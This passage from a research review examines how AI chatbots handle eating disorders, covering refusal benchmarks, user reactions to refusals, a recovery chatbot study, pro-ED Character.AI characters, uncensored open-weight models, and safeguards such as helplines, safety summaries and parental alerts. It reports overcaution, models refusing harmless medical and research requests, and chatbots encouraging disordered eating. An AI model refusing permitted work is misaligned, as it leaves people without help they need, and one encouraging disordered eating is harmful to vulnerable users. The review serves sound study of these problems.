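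We can't learn much about eating disorders from the test, because they aren't among its nine largest categories and none of the smaller ones has more than 18 conversations. A model that refused 5 percent of conversations about eating disorders would have about a 40 percent chance of refusing none in a sample of 18.

*HealMed* (2026) reports similarly low refusal rates for general medical questions in nine languages. Of four models, Gemini 3 Flash never refused, and GPT-4o, the oldest, refused most often, at 0.44 percent, or about 16 of 3,600 replies. Fourteen of those refusals were to questions in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-4o refused none of the 400 questions in English, so a test in English alone would have missed these refusals.

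Some models refuse far more often in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92 percent of harmless research prompts, though this figure comes from only 12 prompts, each sent five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost nothing in the same basic test. Amazon's Nova Pro refused fewer than 1 percent of all the prompts in their basic form, but 87 percent when researchers presented them another way.

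Refusal rates can vary widely by subject within one model. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 blocked nearly all of a test on diagnosing rare diseases, while three other models refused none. The blocks on that test came before the model had written anything, which suggests that a separate filter caused them. On a medical exam, 39 of the 305 blocked replies contained substantial clinical reasoning that the user would never have seen. Anthropic's documentation described handing blocked requests to another model, but the researchers found no sign of this in any of 1,945 refusals.

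An equally broad filter on eating disorders would shut out many people trying to recover, along with their parents and doctors. We have no evidence that any of the main developers has used one, and Claude Mythos Preview refused almost no harmless requests in Anthropic's own test on disordered eating.

A low average over-refusal rate can still hide a high rate for one group. The small models that Pucci and colleagues tested, for example, often refused ordinary requests when the prompt mentioned an eating disorder. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's users mention an eating disorder, and it refuses half of their harmless requests but none of anyone else's. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the overall rate is 0.5 percent, which looks excellent. To reveal the problem, developers would need to report the rate separately for people who mention an eating disorder.

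### How people react to a refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 480 American adults. Each participant asked chatbots eight questions and was assigned a harmless or harmful motive for each. For example, a participant might ask about the benefits of a balanced diet as a nutritionist writing educational material, or as someone preparing a misleading advertisement for a fad diet. The chatbot answered with one of five kinds of prepared reply, and participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, producing 3,840 sets of ratings.

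The table shows how many points the average rating changed compared with a full answer:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Willingness to use again | Frustration | Feeling disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −2.98 | +2.85 | +1.58 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.19 | +2.31 | +1.20 |
| Refusal with a related suggestion | −2.79 | −2.25 | +2.27 | +1.10 |
| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.21 | +1.11 | +0.26 |

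These effects are large for a seven-point scale. A partial answer had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on all four measures. Giving a reason made the chatbot seem much more open about its decision, but only a little more helpful. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Wester and colleagues in which people also found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained or redirected.

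Participants liked full answers best even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive, so we can't tell from their ratings which reply is safest. Someone who wants a dangerous diet would probably also prefer a full answer. Partial answers lowered the chatbot's helpfulness rating by about 0.8 points when the motive was harmless and 2.1 when it was harmful, perhaps because people with a harmful motive more often wanted the missing details.

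The partial answers were also deliberately vague, and the chatbot didn't say it was leaving anything out. That is a poor model for questions about food, because someone with an eating disorder could take vague advice as complete. A safe completion can be open about its limits, but the experiment didn't test one that was. The participants also had nothing at stake, since they were playing a part and the questions didn't concern their own health.

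Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who had used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten professionals. Thirteen of the users surveyed had experienced a refusal themselves.

In the survey, users and professionals rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Both averages are close to the neutral score of 4, and the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. Respondents rated the immediate effects (3.49) as worse than the long-term ones (4.07). The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the scores may make refusals look worse than they usually are.

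In the interviews, people explained why a refusal can hurt. One man, talking to a chatbot about ageing, mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side, and began to worry about what might happen to the things he had told it. A woman said she felt ashamed when a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. One of the professionals warned that people who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

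Some people later changed their minds. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later thought it had been right. Another user came to accept that the response was a safety measure, but still felt that nobody could help. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, but recognised that it could feel like being hung up on.

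The woman who had felt ashamed came to prefer blunt refusals, because at least she knew what was happening. She found gentle redirection harder to spot, and said it spoiled the voice she relied on for support. This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, whose participants disliked blunt refusals most. But those participants saw each kind of refusal only once. People who talk to a chatbot every day may grow tired of gentle replies that work well at first.

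### What people with eating disorders gained from a chatbot

As far as we know, nobody has run experiments like these with people who have eating disorders. The closest evidence is the ten-day study that Winecoff and Klyman describe, reported in *Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024). It used a chatbot built on GPT-4 that was meant to talk about eating disorders, so it gives some idea of what users would lose if the chatbot refused to.

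The participants were 26 women aged 18 to 38, recruited from online support communities. Half had a formal diagnosis of an eating disorder, and the others identified themselves as having one. Each woman first wrote a plan with her goals, warning signs and coping strategies. The researchers asked the women to change or remove unsafe goals, including losing weight. The chatbot then checked messages for the warning signs and suggested coping strategies from the plan.

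Participants explained why they found the chatbot easier to talk to than people. One said she had to be careful how she put things to a counsellor, but didn't have to consider the feelings of an "emotionless robot". Another preferred the chatbot to online support groups because it kept her from comparing herself with other members, which is an important difference from pro-ED forums. A third said the chatbot understood the difference between overeating and binge eating, but her friends didn't.

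A woman with anorexia talked to her husband after the chatbot suggested it, and he offered to help and looked into hospitals. A woman with bulimia said she had not intended to stop until the chatbot made her think about how her symptoms were affecting her relationships. When asked whether they wanted to keep using chatbots like this one for their recovery, 22 of the 25 people who answered said yes.

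But the chatbot also made serious mistakes, such as praising participants for eating less. It told one woman that everything she had eaten that morning was nutritious except the cookie, which could reinforce the idea that some foods are bad. When another wrote only that she suddenly felt tired, it reminded her that she tended to binge when tired. The chatbot was using information about her, as its designers intended, but it treated an ordinary remark as a symptom.

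The women didn't question these mistakes, although the researchers had warned them at the start that the chatbot might give bad advice and encouraged them to judge its replies critically. Many trusted it because it had been trained on so much data. One assumed the data included the experiences of people who had recovered, and another imagined the chatbot as a thin, healthy teacher with control over her eating.

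The study lasted ten days and had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the chatbot improved or worsened anyone's illness. Two of the researchers read the conversations every day in case they needed to step in, which most users of commercial chatbots can't count on. Still, a model that refused to discuss eating disorders would have prevented both the remark about the cookie and the conversation that led a husband to look for a hospital.

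### Characters built to encourage eating disorders

Some people don't have to get past a chatbot's refusals, because another user has already built a character that will tell them what they want to hear. Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users, reports that the platform has more than 10 million characters and 20 million monthly users.

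In November 2024 Futurism reported that some of these characters promoted eating disorders. Its reporters said they were 16 and at a healthy weight. Characters presented as coaches encouraged them to become dangerously thin, and one of these coaches had held more than 13,900 chats. Others played a loving partner to someone with an eating disorder, and one of them told the reporters not to trust doctors or call a helpline.

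Character.AI's terms already prohibited content that glorified eating disorders. The company said through a public relations firm that it would review the characters the reporters had flagged and remove any that broke its rules. It said it moderated characters proactively and after complaints, using lists of blocked words that it regularly expanded. It then removed some of the flagged characters, but others stayed up, as did similar ones.

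The reporters had found all the characters with simple keyword searches. At least one had a respelled name, like the tags on Instagram, but others used ordinary words that a blocklist could have caught. A word list was therefore still failing in 2024, on a service whose model could probably have recognised what the characters were for.

User-made characters also remove one advantage chatbots have over social media, because harmful material no longer stays in a private conversation. One person can write a character and thousands can use it. That makes a character more like a post, and a company can look for it and take it down without reading private conversations.

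Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found communities whose members helped one another build various kinds of harmful characters and get around the underlying models' safeguards. But neither Graphika nor Futurism established whether the people who used pro-ED characters had first been refused by another chatbot or had been using a forum that was banned.

### What happened after Character.AI restricted under-18s?

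In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the company cited questions from regulators and planned to limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day at first, then lower the limit until the ban took effect on 25 November. Teenagers could still use characters to make videos, stories and streams, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Sherwood News reported that some of the heaviest young users got several extra weeks with an hour of chat, to make the change less disruptive.

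This was closer to a community ban than to a refusal, because it ended every conversation, whatever the topic. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on chatbots, found that some users supported sensible limits and a block on sexual content but objected to losing everything. One user said that many teenagers used the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. A chatbot kept using sexual language with another user who had told it they were under age. So some teenagers lost a source of comfort because the company hadn't managed to make the product safe for them.

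Smaller companies tried to attract the users. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and includes interviews with four developers of small chatbot services, some of whom openly recruited there. One said his main users were roughly 16 to 25. Another said he gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few influencers, and that his service now had 100,000.

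These figures come from the developers, who have a reason to make their services sound popular, and they don't show how many users were teenagers who had just lost access. The developer with 100,000 users collected no data on age. Even if all 100,000 had come from Character.AI, they would equal only about one in 200 of its monthly users. There are dozens of such services, so the total could be much larger, but at least one had fewer than 400 users.

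The move may be dangerous even if few people make it. Many of the small services check age only with a tickbox, and two of the developers told the Bureau that they could read users' private conversations. One of these services falsely tells users that all conversations are encrypted. Someone who confides in it about an eating disorder would have less protection than before and would overestimate their privacy.

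Other teenagers may not have moved at all. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* says that the company enforces its age limits weakly, that it is easy to enter a false age, and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. The company announced a new system for checking ages along with the ban, but we don't know how well it works. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reported that use by under-18s had already fallen noticeably after earlier safety measures. Teenagers may have left, or more of them may have claimed to be adults. Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites, doesn't publish separate figures for under-18s, so its data can't show which happened.

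None of these sources reports how many of the teenagers had eating disorders, or whether those with a disorder went on to use a service that encouraged it.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Some people remove the safeguards from open-weight models and share the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such models published on the main public site for sharing them between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. About 89 new models appeared per month until late 2025, and about 338 per month after that. Removing the original doesn't remove the copies, so a developer or host can't withdraw one of these models the way Reddit can close a forum.

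The report also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or hacking, and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37 percent of the total, and none of the main categories was about eating disorders.

These figures measure what is available, not who uses it. One person can publish hundreds of models that hardly anyone runs, while a single model can have thousands of users. Uploads rose nearly fourfold, but we can't infer that use rose as much, let alone that people with eating disorders were turning to these models after refusals. Many people wouldn't know that such models exist, but they could still use one through an ordinary chat page that someone else had set up. One of the developers the Bureau interviewed let users connect models of this kind to his service.

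### How much movement has anyone measured?

One of the six people Tang and colleagues interviewed tried Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and said Gemini couldn't go as deep as they wanted but at least gave some guidance. The person was looking for support, not for something dangerous. This is the only switch after a refusal in our evidence that we can trace to a particular person. The other evidence of displacement between AI services comes from developers' accounts, public posts, or counts of models and characters.

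Public posts are a particularly uncertain guide to where people go. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examined talk of migration on a rival site after Reddit restricted some of its forums, and found that this talk didn't always coincide with activity on the rival site. It also couldn't match accounts across the two sites, so it couldn't show that any particular person had moved. The same caution applies to posts by teenagers asking on Reddit for an alternative to Character.AI, since some will have asked and then stayed, or given up.

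The main reason to expect displacement is therefore that many members of banned pro-ED groups on social media regrouped in others. Even there, researchers mostly counted group members instead of following individuals.

Switching chatbots is easier in some ways than moving a community, because a person can open another chatbot in seconds and doesn't have to persuade anyone else to come. But they may have less reason to leave, because no friends are waiting elsewhere and they can ask the same chatbot again in different words. We don't know which effect is stronger.

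Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to have their use of several services recorded, then look at what they do in the hour after a refusal. A developer can't easily learn this alone, because it sees only that someone has stopped writing. That person may have gone to another chatbot or a pro-ED forum, phoned a friend, or gone to bed.

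## What has worked better than blocking?

A flat refusal leaves people to decide for themselves where to go next. Most alternatives try to influence that choice by pointing people towards help, giving them a safer answer or alerting someone who can step in. Some of these measures look promising, but researchers have mostly recorded people's searches, and developers have mostly recorded their models' replies. As far as we know, nobody has shown that redirecting people, or changing how a general-purpose chatbot answers them, makes anyone with an eating disorder less ill.

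### Advertisements for people searching for pro-ED content

Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements*, tried to change what people searched for without blocking anything. For three weeks in 2016, they bought Bing ads that could appear when someone in the United States searched for a pro-ED term or for "eating disorder". Each ad used one of ten short texts and linked to NEDA, the National Institute of Mental Health or a pro-ED forum. The researchers included the forum because an earlier study had linked it to less harmful online behaviour than other pro-ED communities, and to more searching for treatment.

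They then compared people's searches before and after the ads. They counted a decrease when someone stopped searching for a subject and an increase when someone started.

| Group | People | Pro-ED searches | Self-harm searches | Treatment searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw ads for the pro-ED forum | 87 | −34% | −37% | Rose |
| Saw ads for official sites | 1,676 | −15% | −3% | Fell |
| Saw no study ads | 10,000 | +57% | +4% | Rose, but less than in the forum group |

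At face value, pointing people to a milder pro-ED community worked better than pointing them to official help, and both worked better than doing nothing. The ads for official sites seem to have discouraged people from seeking treatment.

But this was a weaker experiment than the label "randomised controlled trial" suggests. Bing chose among the ad texts at random, but whether someone saw a study ad at all depended partly on an auction against other advertisers, so the people who saw none may have been different to begin with. The group sizes are also odd, because if the three sites had been equally likely to appear, almost 600 people would have seen ads for the forum, but only 87 did.

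The ads appeared on Bing 25,554 times and got 217 clicks, so few of the 87 people can have reached the forum by clicking. Some may have noticed its name and gone there directly, which would have given them less need to search for pro-ED content. Yom-Tov and colleagues think this is unlikely because the same group searched more for treatment. But people who saw no ads also searched more for treatment, and a person can visit a pro-ED forum and look for a psychologist in the same week.

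It isn't clear which ads helped, either. The researchers say one of the most effective ads asked readers whether they wanted to be thinner. But that ad has a positive coefficient for pro-ED searches in their statistical model, which seems to mean more of those searches. People who saw more of the ads searched less about self-harm and more about treatment, but also more about suicide. The researchers say the increase in suicide searches was small and needs further study.

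A result from 87 people whose health nobody measured does not justify a developer sending people to a pro-ED forum. A more useful finding is that people were less likely to click on ads that took a negative view of eating disorders. Someone with mixed feelings about being ill may respond better to a message that acknowledges those feelings than to one that only warns them. Testing such messages intrudes on users' privacy, though, because the researchers had to track logged-in users' searches over many weeks, including searches about suicide.

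### When recovery users joined in

Encouragement to recover can also be unwelcome. In *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing*, Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues (2012) studied 319 pro-anorexia and 172 pro-recovery users of Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Some recovery users put pro-ED tags on their own pictures, apparently so that people searching for thinspiration would see the pictures. They also commented on pro-anorexia users' photos.

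Yom-Tov and colleagues looked at whether pro-anorexia users stopped posting pro-anorexia photos for at least three months while still posting other pictures. Of those who received comments from other pro-anorexia users, 61 percent stopped, compared with 46 percent of those who received comments from recovery users, who also took about 100 days longer to stop. The researchers concluded that the recovery users' comments were counterproductive, perhaps because they made people who already felt isolated feel more so. The site owner who told Udovitch in 2002 that people on recovery sites corrected her language had probably experienced something similar.

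However, the recovery users chose whom to write to. If they picked the people who seemed most ill or most committed, those people would have been less likely to stop anyway. Flickr users could also delete comments, so the researchers saw only the ones that people had kept. In a second analysis, pro-anorexia users posted more after recent comments from recovery users, but those who had received more such comments over the whole period posted less. Someone who stops posting thinspiration may also be just as ill as before.

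A chatbot's reply differs from a stranger's public comment because the person has asked for it and nobody else is watching. The Flickr result is therefore a reason to be careful about tone, rather than evidence that a chatbot shouldn't mention recovery.

### Warnings and helpline messages

Despite their findings about comments, Yom-Tov and colleagues recommended showing a message to people who search for pro-ED terms. They cited a Dutch trial, *Don't get the message* (2009), in which an internet provider put a warning page aimed at first-time visitors in front of the pro-ED sites it hosted. Over a year, the sites recorded about two-thirds as many hits as the warning page, which suggests that about a third of visitors turned back.

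That is a large effect for a page of text, but some people will leave any page that requires another click. If a blank page with a "continue" button had lost 20 percent of visitors, the warning itself would account for only about 13 percentage points of the drop. The hit counts also can't show whether those who turned back went to another pro-ED site.

Chancellor and colleagues favoured advisories too, although use of the nine Instagram tags that carried them had gone up. Advisories may turn away curious readers without affecting the people who write the posts, but the Instagram data covered only posts, so the recommendation rested on a reasonable but untested hope that advisories worked.

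The equivalent in a chatbot is a message with a helpline number. The model can include it in a reply, or the product can display it when a classifier detects a crisis. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it expanded access to crisis hotlines, but it doesn't report how many people called one or whether calling helped. The closest evidence is from the Bing ads for official sites, after which people searched less for pro-ED content but also less for treatment.

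Showing a helpline number has little effect on privacy, because nobody else has to know. The main drawback comes when the message appears at the wrong time or replaces the conversation, which some people experience as rejection. A crisis line may also be the wrong service for someone who has been ill for ten years and is in no immediate danger. The service may also have closed, as NEDA's helpline did in 2023.

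A safe completion can avoid part of this problem by giving the helpline number and still answering what it safely can. OpenAI reported favourable results for GPT-6 Astra's safe completions on difficult requests, drawn from real use and from people trying to cause failures. It measured the model's replies, not what happened to the people who received them. Safe completions also take some autonomy away from users, since the model decides what a person is better off not knowing.

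### Noticing distress over time

Someone might mention in one conversation on Monday that she has just left hospital after treatment for anorexia, then ask in another on Thursday for a week of light dinners. Without access to the first conversation, a model has no reason to treat the request with care.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a way to connect such conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The company also trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to earlier warning signs within the same conversation.

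In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent when the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so 50 percent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent of replies or from 60 to 90. It also doesn't say whether people or other models graded the replies. Users showed no clear preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have made everyday conversations worse.

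So far the system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Eating disorders seem well suited to this approach because their signs often build up slowly. *Detecting Eating Disorders From Social Media Content* (2026), a review, concludes that software can feasibly identify people with symptoms from their posts, and that researchers have begun to combine detection with offers of help. But OpenAI names biology and cybersecurity as the areas where it might extend the method.

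Keeping notes on users' mental state poses a considerable privacy risk, since a company could misuse the notes, lose them or get them wrong. OpenAI's graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. If a note wrongly recorded that a user had an eating disorder, the model might treat her questions about food as warning signs for as long as the note lasted. OpenAI doesn't say whether users can read or correct these notes.

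We know more about who graded OpenAI's earlier work on recognising distress. In October 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists from its own network of clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty. They found that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. This is better evidence than the automated tests published at the same time, which OpenAI says used language models to check replies against its policies.

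The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of replies, which is a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if they would have agreed on half by chance. Even experts, then, often disagreed about what a good reply looked like. The replies covered suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and severe symptoms such as psychosis, but not eating disorders. Nobody checked how the users were doing later.

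### Settings for teenagers

Age-based settings make a model more careful with everyone at the ages when eating disorders often begin, so it doesn't have to work out who is ill.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT that users get automatically if they say they are 13 to 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18. It has stronger protections on several subjects, including eating disorders, and reminds users to take breaks. OpenAI says its rules for this version require the model to put teenagers' safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals."

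OpenAI didn't report any effect on teenagers' safety when it launched this version in August. It has started to publish tests of how its models handle difficult requests from under-18s, including ones about eating disorders. These tests should show whether the model follows the rules, but not whether teenagers are better off. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, has asked how well the guardrails work in practice.

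Break reminders may not do much about eating disorders. In NEDA's 2026 survey, people who said social media had triggered eating-disorder thoughts or behaviour spent about as much time online as those who said it hadn't, but they were twice as likely to find content about bodies hard to avoid. Time did seem to matter for self-harm, which the heaviest users posted about far more often. The survey was about social media, and long conversations with a chatbot may affect people differently. Still, what a chatbot tells a teenager about her body probably matters more than whether it suggests a break.

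These settings take some freedom from teenagers and from adults the software mistakes for teenagers. A healthy 17-year-old athlete may get a more cautious answer than she needs, while a 19-year-old with anorexia gets the adult version even though she is still ill. *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps* (Shrestha, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which does nothing for older people who have or are at risk of an eating disorder.

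Campaigners also disagree with developers about memory. The Journal reports that a representative of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, considered limits on ChatGPT's long-term memory one of the most important safeguards missing from the teenage version. Limiting memory would protect privacy and might make a teenager less attached to the chatbot, but it could also remove the context a model needs to detect an illness developing over several weeks. The developer could keep separate safety notes to preserve that context, but this would bring back some of the privacy problem.

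### Alerting parents

OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025. If a linked teenager's conversation suggests a serious risk, the system sends it to a human reviewer. If the reviewer agrees there is a danger, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and app notification (Axios, *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*, 2025). In August 2026 the company said it was adding alerts about eating disorders.

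The alerts restore some chance that relatives will notice a problem, but limit what they learn. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents can't read the conversations and receive only the information they need to help.

Both the parent and the teenager have to opt in (Fortune, 2026), so many families won't be covered. The teenager can also end the arrangement at any time. This protects young people who have good reason not to trust a parent, but a teenager who is afraid of being made to eat may be among the first to leave.

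False alarms are likely to be common. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some to detect enough of the people in danger. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 1 percent of them urgently need help with an eating disorder. A detector that catches 80 percent of those teenagers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 8,000 correct flags and 9,900 mistaken ones.

Human reviewers could catch many false alerts before they reach parents, if OpenAI checks eating-disorder alerts the way it checks others. But strangers would then read the private messages of thousands of healthy teenagers. Some false alerts would still get through, and a worried parent who starts watching every meal could also do harm. As far as we know, OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts it sends, how many are correct or what families do next.

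### Designing tests with clinicians

These measures can work well only if the people who build them know what a harmful reply looks like. Pucci and colleagues consulted eating-disorder clinicians while writing their prompts, and included situations in which clinicians would consider any compliant reply unsafe. They also counted how often replies contained "food noise", language that might feed the persistent, unwanted thoughts about food that many people with eating disorders have. A test that counts only refusals would miss this harm.

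Nearly all compliant replies contained some food noise, even those to ordinary requests. But the word lists included common foods and cooking methods, so almost any dinner suggestion would have matched. A meal plan from a recovery clinic might score badly too. The lists can help researchers find replies for a clinician to read, but a developer who trained a model to avoid every word on them would make it useless to people who need help eating more.

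Clinicians' judgement has limits as well. For the 2018 trial, 13 staff from an eating-disorder department and 20 members of the public rated the ten ads. The two groups largely agreed on which ads would appeal to people who wanted treatment (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on which would appeal to people looking for weight-loss tips (0.30) or which expressed mixed feelings about the illness (0.25). With only ten ads these figures are imprecise, and the members of the public weren't selected for having an eating disorder. Still, the results suggest that a message may not come across as a specialist expects, which is a good reason to test it with patients.

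Clinicians have also designed entire chatbots. Tessa's original scripted course is the only chatbot programme in our evidence with a measured effect on whether people developed an eating disorder. Sharp et al. (2026) studied JEM, which offers short exercises on body image, and found immediate changes in mood and body image among users who answered questions before and after an exercise. The results don't show how long the changes lasted or how people who left early felt.

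Sarah Barakat, a researcher interviewed for InsideOut Institute's *‘It gave me hope’*, thinks such tools can be very helpful because shame and mixed feelings keep many people from seeking treatment. She also says they need to be part of human-led care. Adding a clinician's advice to a general chatbot doesn't by itself provide that care.

### What people with eating disorders ask for

Shrestha and colleagues interviewed 12 professionals in Australia and held focus groups with 18 people who had recovered from an eating disorder or no longer had an active one. They asked about social media, but many of the answers also apply to chatbots.

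Some participants wanted platforms to ban any post that gave a person's weight or the amount they ate, and one dismissed milder measures, saying that "trigger warnings and blurred posts don't do anything." But after its survey, NEDA concluded that broad bans are "not a clean solution" and that platforms should instead stop promoting harmful content and protect the spaces where people support each other.

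The focus groups most wanted control. One participant asked for settings that people could customise "because it's very different for everyone". Another suggested a prompt after a video where people could say if they wanted anything in it hidden in future. The researchers propose a button that resets a platform's recommendations, so that someone who relapses can start again without leaving social media.

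Several participants would also accept considerable monitoring in return for feeling safer. One suggested that software could detect worrying searches and alert a psychologist. One professional wanted chatbots to connect users with a human being if they disclose something very troubling. But a man in the focus groups was uneasy about using AI for diagnosis or treatment, and thought it should concentrate on finding the systems that harm people. He had also been ashamed to use support services because so many seemed to be meant for young women, so a referral may fail if the person doesn't feel the service is meant for them.

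The researchers excluded people with an active eating disorder to protect them, so we don't know whether people who are currently ill would ask for the same things. Someone looking back may welcome an intervention she would have resented while ill. Most participants were also white women, and most had had anorexia.

A chatbot could more easily offer the control they asked for than a social network can. A user could tell it once that she never wants numbers in answers about food, or that it should ask how she is if she starts talking about meals late at night. Choi and colleagues' participants did something similar when they wrote down their own warning signs for the chatbot to look for. Because the user would choose the rules, the developer wouldn't have to guess whether she was ill, and she could change them as she recovered. She would still have to trust the company with a sensitive fact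 about her health. And people who don't think they are ill, or don't yet want to get better, would probably never turn the setting on.
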